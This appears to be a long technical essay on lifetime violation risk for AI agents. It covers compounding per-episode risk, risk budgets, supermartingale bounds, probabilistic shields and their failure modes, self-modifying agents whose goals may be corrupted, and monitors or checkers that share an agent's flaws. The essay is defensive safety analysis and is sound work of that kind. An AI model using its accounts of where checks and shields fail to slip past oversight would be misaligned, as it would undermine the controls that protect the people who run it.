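How small a risk looks depends on the unit. Suppose that each of the office agent's episodes consists of 20 actions, and each action has an independent one in two million chance of causing a violation. All of these then describe the same agent:

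- one in two million per action
- one in 100,000 per episode
- 1% per day
- 97% per year.

If the company runs 1,000 independent copies, each with the same risk as before, it should expect about ten violations a day and has an even chance of seeing the first within 100 minutes.

A developer could halve the risk per episode without changing the agent, by cutting every episode into two equal parts. Comparisons between agents therefore need a common unit, preferably one tied to the amount of work done. It also helps to report the expected number of violations, which grows in proportion to time. An expected 3.65 violations a year is 36.5 over ten years, whereas multiplying a 97% probability by ten gives a meaningless result. A company that will accept a 1% chance of a violation in a year needs a risk per episode of about one in 36 million.

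Shen and colleagues count *safety-critical opportunities*, occasions on which the agent could break a rule, instead of turns in a conversation. An agent with a rule about deleting files may chat for weeks without such an opportunity. More chat lowers its violation rate per turn but doesn't affect whether it follows the rule when it next deletes a file, unless the long conversation makes it forget the rule.

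A unit can also be too small. Shen and colleagues point out that actions that are each permitted can combine into an unacceptable result. If the office agent must not pay a supplier more than $5,000 in total without approval, six payments of $900 break the rule, though none does so alone. Judging the risk of each payment separately and adding up the results would miss this violation.

### When an agent can last forever

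With a constant positive risk and independent episodes, $(1-p)^n$ goes to zero, so the agent almost surely commits a violation eventually. But the risk need not be constant. Let the risk in episode $k$ be $p_k$, below one and independent of the other episodes. The probability of never committing a violation is then the infinite product

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots$$

This product is positive exactly when the risks are *summable*, meaning that $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is finite.

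If the sum $p_1+p_2+\dots$ is infinite, a violation occurs with probability one by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, because the product of the first $n$ factors $1-p_i$ is at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$, which goes to zero.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then from some episode $m$ onwards the risks add up to less than one half, so by the union bound the agent has a chance of more than one half of never committing a violation from then on. Only finitely many episodes come before $m$, and each has a positive chance of passing without a violation. Because the episodes are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is also positive, and multiplying the two chances gives a positive probability of never committing a violation. The theorem excludes a risk of exactly one because a single such episode would make a violation certain.

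Two examples show how fast the risks have to fall. Start at episode 2, and let the risk in episode $t$ be $1/t$. The probability of no violation up to and including episode $n$ is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac1n.$$

Everything cancels except the last denominator, so the chance of lasting a million episodes is one in a million. The chance of lasting forever is zero, because the risk per episode falls too slowly. If the agent reaches the end of its first year, the risk in its next episode is only about one in 365,000, yet it has just an even chance of completing a second year.

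If the risk is $1/t^2$ instead, each factor is $\frac{(t-1)(t+1)}{t^2}$, and the product up to episode $n$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right) = \frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

This approaches one half, so half of such agents never commit a violation. Nearly all the risk comes early, since the probability of no violation has already fallen to 55% after episode 10.

The boundary lies between these examples, and an agent that is certain to fail can be hard to recognize. Risks of $1/(t \ln t)$ have an infinite sum, so failure is certain. But about half of the agents that get through the first 1,000 episodes also reach a million, and about half of those reach a trillion, which would take the office agent 2.7 million years. No finite record can prove that risks are summable, so anyone who argues that they are has to explain what keeps lowering the risk.

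### Risks that depend on the past

Episodes of a real agent are rarely independent. The product formula still holds if each $p_k$ is defined as the probability of a violation in episode $k$ *given no violations in earlier episodes*. The product of the factors $1 - p_k$ is then the exact probability of no violations, however the episodes depend on one another.

Shen and colleagues proved a version that uses the agent's complete history. Let $h_k$ be the hazard at opportunity $k$, given that history. Suppose there are fixed numbers $\epsilon_k$ such that $h_k \ge \epsilon_k$ after every clean history, except for a set of histories with total probability zero. If $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots$ is infinite, a violation happens with probability one.

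The proof follows the clean trajectories. Let $A_k$ be the event that the first $k$ opportunities pass without a violation. After any clean history, the agent gets past the next opportunity with probability at most $1-\epsilon_k$, so

$$P(A_k) \le (1-\epsilon_k)\,P(A_{k-1}).$$

Repeating this step gives $P(A_n) \le e^{-(\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_n)}$, which goes to zero as before. The argument does not require tasks or model outputs to be independent. If the hazard never falls below a fixed $\epsilon$, the chance of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, the value given by the compounding formula.

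There is a mirror image for upper limits. If the hazard after every clean history is at most $\epsilon$, the agent gets through $n$ opportunities with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) uses this reasoning for physical systems. From a sample of disturbances, it derives a limit $\epsilon$ on the risk of leaving the safe set in one step, and with confidence $1-\delta$ this limit holds from all safe states at once. The system then pays for $\epsilon$ at every step but for $\delta$ only once, because a correct limit stays correct. (The system and its disturbances must not change, naturally.)

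It matters that the lower limit holds after *every* clean history. Judged before the first episode, the agent with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw has a 1% risk of a violation in each episode. Those risks have an infinite sum, yet the agent has a 99% chance of never committing a violation. One clean episode shows that it lacks the flaw, so its hazard is zero from then on.

Even if every hazard is positive, eventual failure isn't certain. Shen and colleagues give an example in which the hazards are independent and equal $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, and the agent has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. An agent can also enter an invariant set, where all later hazards are zero. So their proposition doesn't show that every agent with some randomness must fail, as they explicitly state.

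The paper's main explanation for why the hazard might not fall is that an old instruction may lose its influence on the model as the conversation history grows. This failure also occurred in the paper's experiments. If the hazard stays above some fixed level whenever the history exceeds a certain length, and the history remains that long, the agent will almost surely break the rule. Clearing the history or restating the rule could make one of these conditions false, and the conclusion would then no longer follow.

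Another remedy is to check each action before it takes effect. Suppose a checker stops all but one in 1,000 of the office agent's violations, so that the risk per episode falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. The chance of a violation in the first year drops from 97% to about 0.4%, and it takes 190 years for the chance of at least one violation to reach 50%. That may be enough for the company. Still, a violation remains certain if the agent runs forever, because multiplying every hazard by the same positive number cannot make their infinite sum finite.

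### A billion self-modifications

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that rewrites its own code, with each change to the code counting as an episode. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces a paper on this problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with Marcello Herreshoff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Tiling" agents approve building successors very similar to themselves, which then do the same.

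Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that changes itself a billion times. If each change has an independent one in a billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that at least one change corrupts them is 63%. If the chance per change is one in a million, corruption is practically certain. Yudkowsky therefore wanted no significant part of the risk of catastrophe to recur independently with each change. He denied that he was demanding absolute safety.

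He concluded that statistical tests are the wrong way to approve changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. Even after a good average score on some test problems, each change still carries some risk. With mathematical proof, if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as true as the first. The AI therefore takes the risk of a false axiom only once, much as $\delta$ counts only once for a system with a certified one-step limit. He thought something like proof might be feasible because early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment.

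Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound before approving it may therefore be unable to approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions for agents that use logic, but left the problem open for agents that use probabilities.

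One reader objected to the arithmetic. If the chances of failure at successive changes are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total chance of failure stays below 2%, however many changes follow. The objection is mathematically correct, because independent risks need not be equal, and it is a simple case of the summability theorem.

One participant replied by asking what mechanism would make such chances fall. Another could see them falling only if people or lesser AIs solved many problems for the AI between changes, and found it absurd to think that anyone could know the probabilities well enough to rely on them. The objector pointed to the Chinese economy, which had come much closer to growing continually after long stagnation, and suggested that an AI's goals might become more stable in a similar way. But steady improvement is not enough. If the chance of failure at change $t$ were $1/t$ from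 the second change onwards, the AI would keep getting more reliable, but its chance of surviving a billion changes would be one in a billion. An AI whose risk stayed at one in ten billion per change would have about a 10% chance of failing over a billion changes, though it too would eventually fail if the changes never ended.

In another discussion of the same argument, a reader said that nobody can assume a bug will survive a billion changes, because the fourth generation or the tenth might solve a problem that the original designers failed to solve. The reply was that a bug in the code an AI uses to judge its own changes may also make it mislabel bugs, and could introduce more of them.

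Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on whether the failure is a trap, meaning one the AI can't recover from. If the AI can still recognize and repair a mistake, as with misfiled emails, correction may keep it in good order most of the time. If some mistakes also destroy the ability or the motive to repair them, correction only lowers the risk per change. For example, if each change has a one in a million chance of introducing a serious error, and one such error in 1,000 escapes repair for good, the risk is one in a billion per change. Over a billion changes, that adds up to 63% again. The AI has to keep improving at correction fast enough to stop the total risk from approaching 100%.

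A further reply came from a reader who proposed replacing logic with a *martingale* argument, which balances steps towards failure against steps away from it. In the version that another reader worked out, a number $X_t$ between 0 and 1 measures the AI's condition after change $t$, and it falls to 0, permanently, if there is a catastrophe. Suppose that, given everything so far, the expected value of $X_{t+1}$ is never below $X_t$. Since $X_t$ is at most 1, and is 0 after a catastrophe,

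$$P(\text{no catastrophe by change } t) \ge E[X_t] \ge X_0.$$

This holds for every $t$, so an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. This result is a case of Ville's inequality. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that statisticians now use the inequality to monitor risk continuously without inflating their error rate.

The reader who worked this out doubted that it solved anything, because it seemed to restate the requirement. A calculation supports the doubt. Suppose that $X$ starts at 0.9 and each change has a 1% chance of catastrophe. To keep the expected value from falling, $X$ must rise by about 1% of its value, on average, whenever a change succeeds. After ten successes it has reached 0.995, and an eleventh would have to take it above 1, which is impossible. So the condition can hold only if the risks fall toward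 zero, and the designer still has to find a way to make that happen. The proposer replied that the restatement is useful because it suggests a rule for action, which is to take a risk only if it is expected to yield information that lowers later risks enough to compensate.

Self-modifying agents have since become practical, and many of them accept changes in a way Yudkowsky considered unsuitable for critical code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own codebases, in a line of research that favours changes with higher benchmark scores. The name recalls Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the practical loop: edit the code, run the tests, keep whichever version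 passes more, and repeat. Such systems usually improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well the tests measure improvement.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) comes closer to what the first objector had in mind. It divides one allowance for statistical error among an unlimited number of edits, so the chances of error have a finite sum by design. But the allowance covers only errors in what the agent's checks measure, so the sum leaves out the risk that an edit damages the agent's goals in a way no check detects.

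## Dividing a fixed risk budget over an endless life

A company that accepts a 1% chance that its office agent ever wipes the archive has set a lifetime bound of 1%. It can treat this bound as a *risk budget*, a total probability of violation to divide among episodes. Equal shares would eventually exceed any budget, so the shares have to shrink.

### Shares that shrink with age

Leonhard Euler showed that $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. Goodall and Belardinelli use this sum to divide a budget over infinitely many steps. For a lifetime bound $\delta$, episode $t$ gets the share

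$$\delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

and the shares add up to exactly $\delta$. If the agent's risk in every episode stays within its share, the union bound keeps its lifetime risk at or below $\delta$, however the episodes depend on one another.

With $\delta = 1\%$, the first episode may carry a risk of 0.6%. The thousandth, at the end of the first day, may carry 6 in a billion, and the last of the first year about 5 in 100 trillion. The first ten episodes use 94% of the budget, and all the episodes after the first day may carry a combined risk of about 6 in a million.

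Another schedule allots half of the remaining budget to each doubling of the agent's age. Episode 1 gets 0.5%, episodes 2 and 3 share 0.25%, episodes 4 to 7 share 0.125%, and so on. Each period has half the allowance and twice as many episodes as the one before, so the share per episode falls to a quarter when the age doubles. The result is almost the same as with $1/t^2$.

The starting point of the doubling matters much more. If the company treats the whole first day as one period, that day's 1,000 episodes share 0.5%, the second day gets 0.25%, and the third and fourth days share 0.125%.

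| Episode | Inverse-square shares | Doubling from episode 1 | Doubling from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6% | 0.5% | 5 in a million |
| 1,000th | 6 in a billion | 19 in a billion | 5 in a million |
| 365,000th | 5 in 100 trillion | 7 in 100 trillion | 4 in 100 billion |

Starting with a day raises the share at the end of the year about 800-fold compared with the inverse-square schedule. The first few episodes get a much smaller share, but the company could run those on a copy of its records anyway.

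A retirement date helps even more. If the agent will stop after ten years, equal shares of the 1% are about 3 in a billion per episode, or 60,000 times the inverse-square share at the end of the first year. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that all splits with the same total give the same union bound. If each share also limits an episode's risk given no earlier violation, an equal split gives the best guarantee, but for a 1% budget this only raises the guaranteed probability of no violation from 99% to about 99.005%. The company can therefore choose its schedule according to when the agent most needs to take risks.

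### What could lower the risk so fast

Under any of these schedules, the agent's risk per episode must eventually fall by a factor of about 100 each time its age grows tenfold. Independent checks could achieve this in principle. If each check misses one violation in 100, the company could add one check per tenfold increase in age, and would need only six more by the millionth episode. But checks that rely on similar software probably share blind spots, which keep the risk above some minimum. If that minimum is one in a billion per episode, the risk exceeds what the inverse-square schedule allows on the third day.

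Learning is more promising if the danger comes only from unfamiliar work. Suppose the agent handles 500 kinds of request, and each poses a one in 50,000 risk the first time and none afterwards. The total risk is 1%, however long the agent runs. An agent that becomes steadily harder to mislead can also have a finite total risk, and one that enters an invariant set adds no further risk. In each case, the company must rely on an argument for why the risk falls, because it can't measure a risk of 5 in 100 trillion.

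Sometimes no such argument is available. If every clean-up of old files carries the same one-in-a-million risk of wiping the archive, a 1% budget allows 10,000 clean-ups. Cleaning up less often makes the budget last longer but doesn't increase that number, so eventually the agent has to leave the work to a person or stop doing it. Deferring to a person doesn't remove the risk to the archive, and someone who wipes it once in 100,000 clean-ups is ten times as dangerous as the agent.

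The company could also refill the budget every year, but that would bound the risk within each year, not over the agent's lifetime. If the chance of a violation is 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one violation passes 50% after 69 years.

### A danger score that does not rise on average

Instead of fixing the shares in advance, the company can keep a score $D_t$ of how much danger the agent is in. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 if a violation occurs, and must not rise on average, given everything that has happened so far:

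$$E[D_{t+1} \mid \text{history up to } t] \le D_t.$$

Mathematicians call a process with this last property a *supermartingale*. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that for a non-negative supermartingale and any level $c > 0$,

$$P(D_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{D_0}{c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the probability that the agent ever commits a violation is at most its starting score.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. If we freeze the score when it first reaches $c$, the average of the frozen score still can't rise, so after $n$ steps it is at most $D_0$. The trajectories that have reached $c$ contribute at least $c$ times their probability to this average, so their probability is at most $D_0/c$. This holds for every $n$, and therefore for the whole endless run.

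Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one fixed time, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the time-uniform version of Markov's. Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair casino and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

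Suppose the company starts with ten copies of its archive. In each episode, the agent adds a copy with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, independently of the past. The archive is gone for good if the number of copies $X_t$ reaches zero. A suitable danger score is $D_t = (2/3)^{X_t}$, which equals 1 at ruin. From $x$ copies, its average after the next episode is

$$0.6\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x+1} + 0.4\left(\tfrac23\right)^{x-1} = \left(\tfrac23\right)^x (0.4 + 0.6) = \left(\tfrac23\right)^x.$$

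The score neither rises nor falls on average, so the chance of ever losing the archive is at most $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. A long enough run of losses can use up any number of copies, so the danger never disappears, but it shrinks as copies accumulate. After 100 episodes the average number of copies is 30, and the chance of ever reaching zero from 30 copies is about five in a million.

In this example the bound is exact, because the number of copies changes by one at a time and the score reaches 1 without passing it. If the agent could lose several copies at once, the score could jump past 1 and the bound would usually be too high.

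The chance of ruin depends heavily on how likely the agent is to add a copy. If that probability were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the chance of ruin would be 67%, and at 0.5 ruin would be certain. The calculation also assumes unlimited storage. If the agent has room for only 20 copies, it can't add more once the storage is full, so it will lose the archive with probability one, after about 49 days on average. With room for 50 copies, the loss is still certain but takes almost 26,000 years on average.

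The unused part of a risk budget can serve as a danger score, as long as the score jumps to 1 after a violation. If $B$ remains and the next episode has hazard $h$, the agent subtracts at least $h$ from the budget, so the average score afterwards is at most $h + (B - h) = B$. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever having a violation is then at most the initial budget, even if the agent leaves some of the budget unused in quiet weeks and uses it later for something important. Goodall and Belardinelli recommend a rule of this kind. They subtract only the immediate risk of each step, then adjust the remainder for the agent's survival. Subtracting an action's whole future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly.

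Finding a valid score is the hard part. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to produce one. By design, the score is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. But training penalizes upward drift without ruling it out, so a monitor tracks the score's changes while the system runs.

Even a small drift in a risk score adds up over a long life. Wu and colleagues note that engineers often use *c-martingales*, scores that may rise by up to $c$ per step on average, to certify safety over a limited time. The risk limit after $n$ steps is $D_0 + cn$, where $D_0$ is the starting score. If the score starts at 1% and may rise by one in a million per episode, the office agent's limit reaches 2% after ten days and 100% after 990 days.

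### Dividing statistical error is cheaper

Ville's inequality also lets a company collect evidence about an agent continuously. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital whose language model may release answers only if at most 5% of them fail an automatic check. Their method tests 15 confidence thresholds for releasing an answer by placing imaginary bets against the hypothesis that each one is unsafe. If a threshold is unsafe, the winnings form a supermartingale and will probably never grow large, so large winnings are evidence that the threshold is safe. The method uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and withholds every answer if none has.

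When conditions change, the method can discard old certificates and begin a new testing period. The $j$-th period gets a share of the permitted error proportional to $1/j^2$. Testing time grows slowly as the shares shrink, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the share. For the same safety margin and a total error of 1%, Khosravi and Huo's limit on the average testing time is only about 2.6 times as high in the thousandth period as in the first, although the share is a million times smaller. By contrast, an agent whose risk budget shrank equally fast would have to become a million times safer to stay within it.

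The method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee and continued to release answers in every test. The guarantee limits the fraction of released answers that fail, with a small margin and at all times simultaneously, but it doesn't limit the chance that at least one answer ever fails. It holds only if the model's reliability changes slowly within each testing period.

### Why limits on single actions fail

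A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that fail the check. A *classical shield* blocks every action after which a violation would have positive probability even if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on. It guarantees that a violation never happens, provided the agent starts in a state where such a guarantee is possible, and it never interferes with an agent that already meets the same requirement. Because classical shields can block almost every action, *probabilistic shields* allow actions with limited risk.

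Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show why it isn't enough to limit each action separately. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which an agent's actions and chance together determine what happens next.) Suppose an agent passes two points where it can either take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% risk of disaster, and then a third point with an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit for the whole journey is 20%. One shortcut gives a total risk of 19%, which is acceptable, but two give

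$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%.$$

A shield that allows any action that adds up to 10% risk permits both shortcuts. Whether the second is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, so the shield needs a record of past actions.

Memory doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose an agent's chance of disaster must not exceed 50%. A fair coin decides which of two situations it faces, and in each it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes disaster. The agent stays within the limit if it chooses the disastrous action only after heads or only after tails, but if it does so after both, its chance of disaster is 100%.

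After heads, the shield can observe only that the agent has chosen the disastrous action. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with an agent that would have acted safely after tails and stayed within the limit. If it always allows the action after heads, it must block the corresponding action after tails, which interferes with the other acceptable agent. So no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with an acceptable one. The total risk depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and the shield can't observe that. Heck and colleagues prove that a similar example exists for every limit strictly between zero and one.

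### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

An *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. It never blocks an agent that meets the limit, but it can let through one that doesn't. In the coin example, it allows disaster after either result. A *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the coin example it blocks the disastrous action after either result.

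The two shields also differ on the journey with two shortcuts. An agent that takes the first shortcut with probability one half adds 4.5 percentage points to the lowest possible risk of 10%. The optimistic shield allows this because the limit permits an increase of up to 10 points. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst-case risk of 27.1% and requires a reduction of 7.1 points. It blocks this choice, which reduces the risk by only 4.05 points.

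The optimistic shield becomes more dangerous the longer an agent runs, because it weights each risk by the probability of the exact history that led to it. After seven coin flips, each history has a probability of 1/128, so an action that is certain to cause disaster counts as a risk of only 0.8%, which fits within an unspent budget of 1%. The office agent's exact history would soon be so improbable that the shield would stop almost nothing.

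A *saturated shield* is a compromise that keeps every agent within the limit and can't permit any more behaviour without losing that guarantee. In the coin example, one such shield permits disaster only after heads and another only after tails. Neither is better in general, so the designer has to decide which behaviour is more useful.

Heck and colleagues build towards a saturated shield step by step. They start with a classical shield and go through a list of choices that an agent has made or proposed, adding a choice only if the most dangerous agent that the enlarged shield permits would still meet the risk limit. The order matters, because accepting a useless choice early can rule out a valuable one later. An offline version uses records collected in advance. An online version blocks a new risky choice the first time but may permit it from the next run onwards. It has to wait until the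 run ends because, if it updated immediately, it could permit disaster after a coin lands heads in one run and after it lands tails in another, which would give a total risk of 100%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead lets the agent choose how to divide the risk. Before the coin lands, for example, the agent could assign all the permitted risk to heads. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests, this method earned lower rewards on all four tasks than their simpler shield, apparently because the extra choices made training harder. Their shield permits an action only if taking it and then switching to a cautious backup policy forever would keep the risk below the current share. Any later violation follows some last permitted action, and the shield counted the risk of that violation when it permitted the action. The lifetime risk is therefore at most the sum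 of the shares, plus any risk that the backup policy carries from the start.

### What the shields did in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows results for a greedy agent that ignored safety, with risk limited to 20% per run. Each cell after the second column gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices the shield allowed. The per-action shield limits how much risk any single action may add.

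| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical | Per-action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 6.2%; 87% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; about 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |

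The per-action shield broke the limit in two tasks, where it allowed nearly every choice. In the large drone task it happened to meet the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed that result. In practice, the pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield did no better than the per-action shield. The online shield came close to the offline one without needing records in advance. For agents that chose at random, the new shields often allowed barely more choices than the classical shield.

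These are small simulated worlds, and the shields had a complete and correct model of each. The limit also applies to a single run, after which the world resets. To get a lifetime bound for the office agent, a designer would have to treat its whole life as one run. The agent would then almost never face exactly the same history twice, so a list of accepted histories would be little use. Shields that ignore the past can reuse a decision whenever the same state returns. In the power-management task, an offline shield of this kind allowed 92%, slightly more than the 91% allowed by one with memory. In the small drone task, it allowed only 24%, compared with 66% for the one with memory.

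### Shared budgets for agents without a reliable model

Nobody has a complete model of what an office agent may encounter. Shields that work without such a model usually look only a few steps ahead, so they can miss dangers that develop slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate whether the agent will complete a whole multi-step manoeuvre safely. This made training in a simulated city considerably safer with no loss of task performance, but the shield can still allow a dangerous manoeuvre if the network's estimate is wrong.

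Developers of agents built on language models have begun to count the risk of each action against a shared budget. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give each step of a task a risk score, based on fixed rules and another model's judgement. Before a step, their system samples several possible outputs and combines their scores, giving extra weight to the highest. It compares the result with what remains of the task's budget, so a risky step early on leaves less room for later ones. On one model, this reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in the data the agent reads from 45.5% to about 14%. But the budget is measured in risk scores, so it doesn't limit the probability of a violation.

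Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, apply the idea to many agents at once. In the main simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted them all to buy, checks on individual orders approved every purchase. The fleet exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, and its losses averaged 2.4 times the limit, or 48 times with 1,000 agents. A shared account that reserved money for likely losses before each order kept the fleet within the limit in all 300 runs by admitting only 14% of orders during the rush.

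An emergency stop was less effective because it reacted only after the agents had committed to their orders. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit even with instant information, and 2.2 times with a delay. But the shared account depends on correct charges. If the system treats a final contract as a refundable order, or treats losses with a common cause as independent, the company can lose more than its limit while the account still shows money left.

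## Unknown failure rates and what finite testing can show

A company can divide a risk budget only if it knows how much risk each episode carries. For a new agent, the company usually has only an estimated average for agents of that kind, and agents with very different futures can share the same average.

### One average, different fates

Suppose 10,000 companies each install an agent of a different design, and on average one episode in 10,000 contains a violation. If every design has exactly that risk, independently in each episode, 63% of the agents have committed a violation after 10,000 episodes each. Suppose instead that 1% of the designs violate once in 100 episodes and the rest never do. The average is the same, but after 10,000 episodes each, only about 1% of the agents have committed a violation, and that share never rises further. Both groups commit about 10,000 violations in total,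 but in the second group 100 agents commit all of them.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved that the first case is the worst one possible. Let $Q$ be the unknown risk per episode, and let $q$ be its average. If the episodes are independent once $Q$ is fixed, the probability of getting through $n$ episodes without a violation lies between two limits:

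$$(1-q)^n \le E[(1-Q)^n] \le 1-q.$$

The lower limit applies if every design has the same risk $q$. The upper limit applies if a fraction $q$ of the designs violates in every episode and the others never do.

The lower limit holds because removing a design's risk raises its chance of getting through every episode by more than doubling the risk lowers it. An agent with a risk of one in 10,000 per episode has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 episodes. If half the designs have twice that risk and half have none, the average risk is the same, but their chances are 14% and 100%, which average 57%.

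Putting the average failure probability into the compounding formula therefore gives a pessimistic answer, which is usually the safer kind of error. But the error can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two systems. Strigini and Wright describe a system that is known to fail once in 10,000 uses, which gives it a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. A second system has an average risk 100 times as high, but because almost all of that risk comes from a 1% chance that the system is useless, its chance of surviving 1,000 uses is nearly 99%.

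For a given average failure rate, wider uncertainty around that average raises the predicted chance of survival, so a regulator who insists on a wide range out of caution gets a more optimistic prediction. Officials also have a reason to prefer the predictable system even if it is more likely to fail. If the unpredictable one fails, investigators may discover that it was certain to fail, and the people who approved it will look reckless.

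The result concerns only the first violation, so it doesn't generally bound the chance of, say, more than ten repairable violations in a year. It also assumes that the risk stays constant and that a single unknown number describes it.

When a separate checker screens an agent's actions, the failure rates of both are unknown, and multiplying their averages can understate the risk. Suppose 1% of agents would try to wipe the archive in every episode and the rest never would, while 1% of checkers would let every attempt through and the rest would stop them all. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the archive in the first episode, which is correct if the two faults are unrelated. If the agent and the checker run on the same model and one flaw causes both faults, the risk is 1%.

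### The probability of perfection

Most of the agents in the second group last forever because they have no flaw. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a system "perfect", meaning it will never fail critically however long it runs, though it may depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways. Nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby work with the probability that it is.

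Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so its designers had to show only that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be perfect.

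Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems would give the wrong rate of joint failure, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of the hard ones and on none of the easy ones. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently on the hard demands, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, while multiplying their rates gives one in a million. Experiments have also found that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently.

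Littlewood and Rushby multiply different numbers. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Both can fail only if the simple one is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The last step is valid because the simple system is either perfect or imperfect from the time it is built, and the next demand can't change that. The bound is conservative because it counts an imperfect simple system as failing whenever the complex one does.

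An assessor who is unsure of both numbers has to allow for both being worse than expected. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple way to do this by adding the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident in an upper limit on each number, the two 5% doubts add up to 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the product of the numbers is no higher than the product of the limits.

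The office agent's permission system can serve as the simple system. Suppose the agent tries to delete the archive once in 1,000 episodes, and there is a 1% chance that the permission system has a flaw that could let such a command through. The risk per episode is then at most one in 100,000. The agent can delete the archive only if the flaw exists, so the lifetime risk is at most 1%. If episodes were independent, the same per-episode bound would allow the chance of losing the archive in the first year to be as high as 97%. Hardware faults would add to the lifetime risk, but Littlewood and Rushby leave them out for simplicity.

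As Zhao and colleagues point out, a probability of perfection therefore limits the risk of failure over a system's whole lifetime. A limit on the risk per demand has to tighten as the number of demands grows to keep the lifetime risk the same, but a 99% probability of perfection gives 99% confidence that the system won't fail over any number of demands.

The 99% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues treat software development as a random draw from all the programs a given process might produce, and use earlier programs from the same process as evidence. If many of these have run for years without failing, the process probably produces perfect programs often. Even then, nobody can know which of them were perfect, because a program that has never failed might still have a rare fault.

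Many engineers don't believe any claim that software is faultless. Strigini and Wright think the claim is plausible for very simple programs, though they admit that no known method guarantees it and that proofs can contain errors. A language model that gives every possible text a positive probability can't be faultless, but the simple software around it might be.

### Copies of one model

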